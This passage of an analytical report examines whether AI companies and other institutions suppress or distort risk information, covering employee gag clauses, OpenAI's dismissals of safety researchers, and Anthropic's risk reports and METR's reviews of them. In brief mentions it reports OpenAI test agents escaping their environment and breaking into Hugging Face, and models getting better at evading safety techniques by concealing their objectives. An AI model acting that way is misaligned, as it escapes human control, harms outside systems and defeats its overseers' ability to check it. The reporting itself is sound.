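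S&P settled in February 2015, agreeing to pay $1.375 billion, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, and no court ruled on the merits, but it acknowledged a list of facts in the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. These facts show that commercial pressure had influenced what S&P told investors about risk before its dispute with the government began. In 2005 S&P slowed the release of a new rating model after a bank warned that the model would make it lose business. In February 2007 its staff recommended public warnings about parts of roughly 30 mortgage deals, and a committee cut the number to 11. S&P then kept rating investments that contained such mortgages, without allowing for the downgrades it expected, until it issued warnings on 612 classes of mortgage bonds that July.

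S&P also withdrew its retaliation claim and acknowledged that the documents the government had provided so far did "not support its allegation". Delery put the number of those documents at about 290 million in *Remarks for Acting Associate Attorney General Stuart Delery Press Conference Announcing Settlement*.

### Was the lawsuit a reprisal?

The withdrawal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government made it a condition of dropping its claims, which gave S&P a strong financial reason to agree whatever it believed. A lawyer commenting on FindKnowDo's *S&P Reaches Settlement with DOJ* found it curious that the government had insisted on a retraction, since the retaliation claim had no bearing on whether S&P was guilty. Still, if S&P had found proof of retaliation, it could have used it to bargain for a much smaller payment or presented it at trial.

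The lawsuit's timing is weak evidence of retaliation. It came 18 months after the downgrade, but the investigation lasted 39 months, and anything else S&P did to annoy the government during that time would also have come before the lawsuit. Keker's point that the government sued only the agency that had downgraded it is slightly stronger evidence, but a government choosing at random among the three big rating agencies would have picked S&P a third of the time. In January 2017 Moody's, which had not downgraded the US, agreed to pay the Justice Department and a group of states nearly $864 million over its own mortgage ratings.

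An early investigation does not rule out a mixed motive, because officials might have settled quietly with S&P if they had not been angry about the downgrade. On the public evidence, though, retaliation is unproven and probably wasn't the main reason for the lawsuit. Argentina's case is much easier to judge because its government fined the consultancies for the estimates themselves, not for another offence that might have been a pretext. Anthropic's legal dispute with the US government is closer to S&P's case, since the two sides disagree about the reason for the penalty.

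### How a penalty affects other firms

A fine on one consultancy can discourage the others from publishing unwelcome assessments. In Argentina, there is good evidence that threats changed behaviour, since most of the threatened economists reportedly complied. The threats plausibly also affected economists whom the government never contacted, but this is an inference. The S&P lawsuit, whatever its motive, evidently did not silence other rating agencies permanently, since Fitch downgraded the United States in 2023 and Moody's did so in 2025. Nobody can tell whether they would have acted sooner without the lawsuit.

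Firms that need government contracts or licences are probably the most exposed. A consultancy could appeal against a $125,000 fine and eventually win, but if a ministry did not renew its contract, there might be no decision to appeal. The seven provinces that stopped publishing fit this pattern because they relied on federal money. But they were governments, not firms, and Cavallo did not compare them with provinces that relied less on federal money, so the claim about firms is mostly inference.

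The evidence is strongest for the value of independent measurement. Without Cavallo's index, the public would have had to choose between a government with a motive to lie and consultancies with small samples. He could collect the data from abroad without anyone's permission because supermarkets display their prices publicly. Investors in 2007, by contrast, could not see S&P's internal warnings about failing mortgages. Exposing the distortion did not end it. Cavallo put his first index online in March 2008, but INDEC's figures remained unreliable until the government changed in 2015.

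The Congress index shows that a protected speaker can keep unwelcome figures in public view, though how many people the index persuaded is unknown. It was vulnerable because immunity covered the deputies who read out the average but not the economists who calculated the estimates. If enough of those economists had stopped work, the deputies would have had nothing to publish.

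## What stops AI company employees from warning the public?

AI companies can keep employees quiet in some of the ways that drug companies and government press offices did. They can review research before publication, ban criticism by contract, or fire people. Employees may also stay quiet without being told to, because they want to protect their shares, their visas or their chances of another job.

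### Google and OpenAI before 2026

In 2020 Google began asking its researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before writing about "sensitive topics", such as software that infers people's emotions or race. In December of that year, Reuters reported that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, left the same month. She had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and a manager told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She replied that she would agree on a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions. Google answered that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that she had submitted the paper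 for review only a day before its deadline and that it ignored relevant research. The conference's referees accepted the paper, which weakens his complaint about the research but not the one about the deadline.

OpenAI relied more on its exit agreements, which threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares until the news site Vox exposed them in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign, though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. When OpenAI dropped the clause, it said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but the threat alone may have kept people quiet.

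In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risk and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

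Companies then loosened some contracts. In July 2024 Anthropic, which had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Contracts were only part of the problem. Kokotajlo described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what it considered fit to publish.

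Kokotajlo had already left when he said this, but Miles Brundage, who worked on preparing for AGI, gave a similar account when he resigned that October. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted his published research. He also hoped that people would believe him more readily once he had left, because they often dismissed warnings from industry as hype. Brundage left on good enough terms to ask OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to comment on drafts of his resignation post.

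### OpenAI's three dismissals

By September 2026, OpenAI's safety researchers were speaking very freely in public. Mikita Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang warned about the dangers of rushing towards AI that improves itself. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed all three, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

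OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and it alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, reported that *The Wall Street Journal*'s sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

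Much of the dispute goes back to July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Meanwhile, Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of bad intentions, but some new designs could make that reasoning harder to read.

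In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues answered several accusations and rumours. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would show whether their answers are right.

| Subject | The researchers' account | Evidence that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A news article about less monitorable models | None of the three leaked it, and it undermined their own work | Proof of who did |
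| Korbak's contacts with METR | He tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing | His messages, and the rules in force when he sent them |
| Balesni's contacts with outsiders | He removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed and understood that senior staff supported the work | The documents and his managers' replies |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had permission, and OpenAI failed to remove the access when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes | Access logs and her requests to the IT department |
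| Rumours that they had shared a board-level memo | OpenAI never raised it with them | A specific accusation |

OpenAI replied that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, according to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*. The company gave no details of the breach. It said it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns, and that its staff have "often spirited and highly critical" debates about safety every day. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

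The letter confirms that Korbak talked to METR, that Balesni shared material outside the company and that Wang opened an email she should not have seen. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what they were permitted to do. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no more details. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job.

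The public posts may have had nothing to do with the dismissals. The researchers didn't blame the posts in their letter, and other OpenAI staff had made similar statements. If the dismissals were a reprisal, OpenAI was more likely punishing the researchers for their dealings with outside experts. Such a reprisal could still reduce what the public learns, because outside evaluators depend on employees to help them understand what they are looking at.

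OpenAI had faced similar accusations before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, and The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* noted that nobody outside knew what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner said that the document contained nothing secret and that he was really fired for sending the board a memo about weak security, according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, which warns that this is only his side of the story. In another case, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed its plans for AI erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", the radio station KFGO reported.

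Some disputed dismissals would happen even at a company that never punished critics. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, 400 of them open critics, and dismisses 20 people a year for leaks without considering their opinions. On average, two of the 20 will be critics, and each of those dismissals may look like a reprisal. Safety researchers are also more likely than most staff to break rules on dealing with outsiders, because working with outsiders is often part of their job.

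The best test would be whether OpenAI treated less critical employees the same way for sharing similar information, but OpenAI has not said whether it did. It may have good reasons for its silence, such as the researchers' privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would help the remaining staff whoever is right about the dismissals.

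### A lifelong ban on criticising Google

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned on October 20, 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had worked on making electricity grids more efficient. Biddle (2026) pointed out in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to what the company was already doing, not to a future AI catastrophe. She spoke to journalists although her contract banned her from criticising Google. She had been ready for Google to fire her for her activism, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that "being sued by Google is different".

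Her colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same ban. *The Washington Post* saw one of these contracts. The non-disparagement clause continued after the employee left and had no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Google has not disclosed how many people the clause covers.

Dozens of Google employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Two employees told the *Post* anonymously that such terms made it harder to tell the public about AI's possible consequences. One said such disclosures were often "the only way that people find out" about harms (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

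A Google executive told staff that the company does not enforce the ban against people who have left. Google also said it had recently removed the post-employment ban from contracts for new hires and had internal channels for safety concerns. "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," a spokesperson said, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. But IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that existing contracts had not changed.

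Employees wanted Google to delete the clause from those contracts too. Deleting it would matter because the ban has no end date and could still apply after the executive who promised not to use it has left. An engineer who leaves in 2027 and wants to criticise Google in 2040 would have to trust whoever runs the company then. Google's concessions also help only people who leave, because it removed the part of the contract that extended the ban beyond employment. A researcher who stays and wants to warn the public may be no freer than before.

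British law protects some whistleblowers whatever their contracts say, but Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that this protection does not cover every public criticism. One employee argued that if Google could not enforce the clause in employees' contracts, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". The clause could also be standard wording that nobody at Google had thought about for years, but that explanation became less convincing when employees complained and Google still kept it.

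The clause didn't stop Liguori, who told Ette Media (*'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'*, 2026) that the real limits on speaking differ from the ones people perceive. She had a harder time being heard inside Google. By her account, a senior manager refused to let her discuss Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with Israel, at a team meeting. When she shared news articles about it on internal channels, Google deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a policy against "aggressive language".

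Employees may also have come to see complaining as pointless. Protests by Google employees once led the company to back out of a military contract, but Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that their leverage appeared limited after Google's 2026 deal with the Pentagon. Liguori and more than 600 colleagues had petitioned the chief executive against the deal without success.

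### What people say after leaving

If employers suppress warnings, people should become more outspoken when they leave. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a poor test of this, even though it seems to fit. He had spent only four months there, and Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him without leaving. Measuring Anthropic's influence on Coxon would require comparing his warning with what he had said publicly as an employee.

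His resignation is more informative about his colleagues, because he claimed that people building AI privately feared it could kill everyone. Outsiders could not check this directly, but they could watch whether others in the industry agreed. Wang posted her warning in response to his resignation, and Balesni's estimate came in the same weeks. Timur Kuran's theory predicts roughly this pattern when many people hide the same opinion and one of them is the first to voice it publicly.

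Besides the theory, another possible explanation is that some researchers spoke out because the attack on Hugging Face that summer had frightened them, rather than because they had become braver. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports that others told the US broadcaster NPR that AI companies were racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind.

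Liguori is easier to judge because there is a record of what she said inside Google. More than a year before she resigned, she wrote a letter to her immediate colleagues saying that Google was complicit in genocide. Breese's publication, openDemocracy, has seen the letter. After leaving, she said much the same in public.

People who publish their reasons for resigning are not typical of everyone who leaves. One OpenAI researcher explained in *The New York Times* that she had left over plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could manipulate users. Someone who leaves for a better salary has no reason to write such an essay. Resignation letters therefore probably make former employees look more alarmed than they are on average, although contracts and fear of reprisal have the opposite effect by keeping some worried employees quiet.

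### How many employees stay silent?

A survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing company, found that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once, according to *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026).

The headline, "82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety", is narrower than the question Movchan asked, which covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. An engineer who once kept quiet about a chatbot's poor arithmetic would count. The question was also about internal meetings, not public warnings, and "AI workers" is a much broader group than the staff of the few companies that build the most capable models.

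The 82% figure means little unless we know how many people answered and how the agency found them. Suppose that only half of all AI workers had ever stayed silent in this way, but that they were four and a half times as likely as the others to answer a survey about it. The result would then be 82%, however many people answered. A marketing agency also benefits when its figures get into the news. The survey is some evidence that AI workers hold things back at work, but it doesn't show that 82% of AI company employees are hiding a danger from the public.

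The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns to protect AI employees, runs a better-designed survey. The survey is open only to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks what concerns they might raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. Coventry University helped develop it, and the university's ethics board approved the questions. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to rank companies.

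AIWI's survey has to keep respondents anonymous while confirming that they work at these companies. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI relies on how it recruits them, on questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and on checks for inconsistent replies. It promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch impostors. A nervous employee might notice the contradiction and decide not to take part. If the most frightened employees stay away, the survey will underestimate fear.

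Survey researchers have a partial solution called randomised response. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it's heads and tells the truth if it's tails. If 700 out of 1,000 people say yes, about 500 of them did so because of the coin. The other 200 came from the 500 or so who told the truth, so the real share is about 40%. Even if the researchers knew who gave each answer, they couldn't tell whether a particular "yes" was true. But the method needs a large sample, and frightened people might still not trust it.

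### Shares, visas and a small job market

When Movchan asked why people had stayed silent, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing shares. These percentages are no more reliable than the 82%, but both fears make sense.

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years. Suppose an engineer is due to receive $4 million in shares, a quarter each year. If the company dismisses the engineer after one year, the engineer loses $3 million without the company breaking a promise or enforcing a gag clause. A public warning could also reduce the value of shares that have already vested. Former employees may also need the company's permission to sell shares that don't trade on a stock market.

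Wealth can also make employees more willing to speak out. An engineer with several million dollars in the bank can afford to lose a job far more easily than a government scientist. The pressure to stay quiet is probably greatest on people who have been promised a fortune but have not yet received most of it.

Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the country. In the United States, workers on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled professionals, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. This gives them a strong reason to be careful about speaking out, though there is little evidence on how often it has kept AI company employees silent.

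Few companies build the most capable models, and people often move between them. Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, Balesni came from the evaluator Apollo Research, and Wang came from the British government's AI Security Institute. In such a small field, a critic's next manager may well know their previous one. A bad reference can be given verbally, so the critic might never learn why an application failed.

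Noncompete clauses can further limit where employees who speak out can work. DeepMind's British contracts have barred some staff from joining competitors for six months, or a year for senior researchers, according to TechSpot. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that Google defended these terms as standard. Some employees receive full pay while they wait, so the main drawback is a year away from a field that changes every month. California bans such clauses, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff in San Francisco have more freedom to change jobs. Demand for AI researchers also protects critics, because a company that refuses to hire them may lose them to a rival.

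### Employees who criticise openly

Fear does not appear to silence most AI employees. 394 OpenAI employees openly signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 petition about the pace of AI development. Two years earlier, all four people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter while still at OpenAI did so anonymously. Former staff also criticise their employers by name. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes campaigning inside Google against its sales to US immigration agencies and its military AI deal.

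Some people at AI companies do speak up about risk. Those who criticize openly are not necessarily right, since, as Spider's Web observes, an employee may misjudge a danger or lack the full context.

Signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than speaking alone, because a company can hardly fire them all. The petition also can't show how many people wanted to sign but were afraid to. OpenAI's firings came after most of this openness and may have made people more cautious.

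Companies try harder to control confidential information than employees' opinions about risk. Balesni said publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and OpenAI did not publicly object, but it dismissed him and two colleagues over the handling of confidential information. An employee who says "our new model failed this test on Tuesday" reveals a fact that others could check, and probably breaks a confidentiality agreement, while saying "I think this technology is dangerous" reveals only an opinion. Some of that secrecy is legitimate, but because of it the public can hear much more about how worried AI researchers are than about the evidence that worries them.

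## Do AI companies understate or overstate risk?

An AI company could gain by either understating or overstating risk. It has reason to understate a danger because alarming news can put off customers and attract regulators. But it also has reason to overstate one, because alarm can make its product look powerful and may encourage lawmakers to pass rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

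The two explanations predict different evidence:

| Where to look | If companies understate risk | If companies overstate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private documents | More alarming than public ones | Calmer than public ones |
| Outside checks | Evaluators find more danger than the company reported | Evaluators find less |
| Statements over time | Calmer as the company has more to lose | More alarming when the company needs money or attention |
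| Lobbying | Against rules on dangerous AI | For rules that burden smaller rivals |

### Is talk of extinction a sales pitch?

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and admitted he was afraid of it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own benefit. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups.

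Other critics had been saying for years that the dangers of AI were overstated. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with free, open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of much the same thing. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom as another kind of hype. They argue that doomsayers and boosters both exaggerate what the software can do and distract people from the harm it already causes.

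Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Sacks a week later. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California safety law that places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would be bad business. This is a good reply to the charge about startups but a weaker one to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its larger rivals, since a company that already has a big safety department pays less to comply than a company of the same size that has to build one.

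The accusers had interests too. Sacks's firm invested in AI startups, and Meta was giving away models that strict rules might have restricted.

The lobbying record doesn't fit well with the theory that AI companies warn of extinction in order to be regulated. Such companies should welcome regulation, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a strict California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The theory therefore fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, although a sincerely worried company would also have supported the bill.

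Most of the richest sellers of AI play down its dangers, which they presumably wouldn't do if fear sold AI. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he had invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, partly because of what lawmakers might think. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. These examples fit the theory that AI companies understate risk. But talking about danger may help a newcomer more than it would help Nvidia, because a newcomer has to convince donors and recruits that it matters.

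Critics can also cite *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, when asked for the one thing about AI that worried them most. Company leaders evidently talk about extinction more than a typical researcher does. But a researcher could think AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and still name misinformation, because it is happening now. Five percent was the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent disaster when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. To prove distortion, critics would have to show that the executives don't believe what they say, not just that they are unusually worried. So far nobody has produced a memo like the tobacco lawyer's that shows this.

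### What executives said as the stakes grew

Sam Altman's statements about AI risk have changed a great deal. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction, and the only downside it specified was disruption to jobs.

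Up to that point, his record fits the understatement theory, since he became calmer as OpenAI turned into a large business. It also fits a cynical version of the overstatement theory, in which he used fear to raise money for the company and stopped once it had paying customers.

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did something neither theory predicts: they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI had far more to lose from alarming people in 2026 than in 2024. Altman may have changed his mind twice. A shared limit would also hold back OpenAI's competitors, and a proposal commits OpenAI to little until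 somebody agrees to it, so his words are weaker evidence than a decision to delay a model would be.

Amodei's estimates have been steadier. In 2023 he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and in September 2025 he put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Between those two statements, Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $183 billion. If his estimate depended on money, it should have changed. His emphasis did change. In 2024 he published a long essay about how good the future could be, partly because people saw him as a prophet of doom. Then in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down.

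### Anthropic and the factor of two

Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company publishes its own assessment of its models' dangers, allow a stricter comparison than speeches do. Anthropic let the evaluator METR read the private version of its August 2026 report, so outsiders know something about how it differed from the public version.

One danger in the report is that AI will speed up AI research until people can no longer keep up with the results. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, and that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

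The figure of two mattered because Anthropic's own safety policy uses it to define a threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, not just more computing power. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, without having seen the unredacted evidence.

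*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

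In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought Anthropic had understated how close it was to its own early-warning threshold, and found it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold by then.

This is at most a mild case of distortion. Anthropic's public sentence was a fair summary of its central estimate, but the company left out that it privately thought it might be wrong on the very point readers would care about.

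Anthropic's public position on whether it had met the threshold then went from "not yet" to "met" in less than three months. In September it put the speed-up in its research at 1.5 or more. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5, and on November 10 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed. Either Anthropic's research really did speed up that much over the autumn or METR's scrutiny changed what the company was willing to say, and the dates alone don't show which.

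METR's estimate is too uncertain to prove that Anthropic was wrong in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on a composite of many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress did double and the causes simply add up, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is still "not yet by a factor of 2".

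### Which speed-up?

A company that wanted to impress or reassure people could choose among several honest numbers. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast.

Cotra shows how both could be true. Suppose better software and more computing power each used to supply half of a model's improvement. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total requires software progress to triple (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Software progress itself depends on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times at the start, and perhaps 10 by now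 because the easy discoveries are gone. That is close to what the staff reported, although METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

A company could therefore have claimed "12 times" in an advertisement and "less than double" in a reassuring press release in the same month, and been sincere both times. Anthropic published the lower figure in its August report, which is some evidence that it does not always exaggerate when it can.

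Outsiders' forecasts were further off. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects AI to go badly, was surprised that others were surprised, because people inside the companies had been warning loudly that progress was speeding up. Some listeners may have discounted this roughly correct warning because they believed that AI companies exaggerate.

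### What Anthropic removed

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research. METR did not back this defence, and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

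Hiding a technical secret counts as distortion when outsiders need the secret to judge the danger, as they did here. But Anthropic might have hidden it even with no money at stake, because a method for speeding up AI research could make the whole industry more dangerous if it spread. Anthropic would have made the same cuts for commercial or safety reasons, so readers can't tell from the redacted pages which it acted on.

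Anthropic's behaviour on other occasions helps a little in interpreting these redactions. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. Anthropic evidently doesn't use this power by habit, but it did use it heavily on the subject that would interest its competitors most.

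Anthropic also left METR's unwelcome conclusions in place, whereas Boots kept Betty Dong's conclusions about thyroid drugs out of print for 27 months. Withholding only the evidence, as Anthropic did, is better for the public but still makes the conclusions easier to dismiss. AP (2026) could report that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, but AP's readers could not check the strongest evidence for this.

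A government could see the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but he wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

METR had criticized Anthropic's evidence before, when it reviewed the same part of the February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but said the report didn't establish this (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the models look slightly less capable than the survey showed. The miscount was probably careless, but it matters because the survey was small.

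### What the law made Anthropic tell investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies must publish before they first sell shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if such a filing misstates or omits a material fact, one that a reasonable investor would consider important. A company takes a much smaller legal risk when it leaves something out of a blog post.

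About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to Nolan. Anthropic warned that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. It wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure whether they were safe. The damage from an AI catastrophe could also be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

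Those warnings made headlines, including ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing the danger down "quite a lot". He complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem, to sound like a normal business. He has a point about the wording, because a technology that "could" pose a risk to humanity might have a one in a million chance of destroying it, or the one in four at the top of Amodei's range.

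The length of the risk section is poor evidence of whether a company understates or overstates risk. Lawyers list every danger they can think of, because an investor who was warned about something will find it hard to sue over it later. This pushes companies towards long lists of risks with few probabilities attached. Investors learn more from specific admissions, such as the one about models concealing their objectives.

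The law also discourages companies from describing an existing problem as something that might happen. US appeal judges have allowed lawsuits against Alphabet and Facebook to proceed on that basis. That makes the phrase "may imminently meet" awkward, because METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold in the summer. But whether it had was a matter of judgement, and Anthropic updated the filing about a week later.

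In Anthropic's risk report, AI that speeds up AI research is a hazard, but in the S-1, as Mowshowitz reads it, it is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. In the autumn of 2026, the company therefore had reasons both to overstate and to understate the size of the speedup, because a high figure might excite investors but also trigger the company's own safety rules.

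### Bad news that companies published themselves

OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face. Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident in September 2026. OpenAI's acknowledgment is evidence against the view that AI companies hide whatever embarrasses them, but only modest evidence, because Hugging Face could have disclosed the break-in itself if OpenAI had stayed silent.

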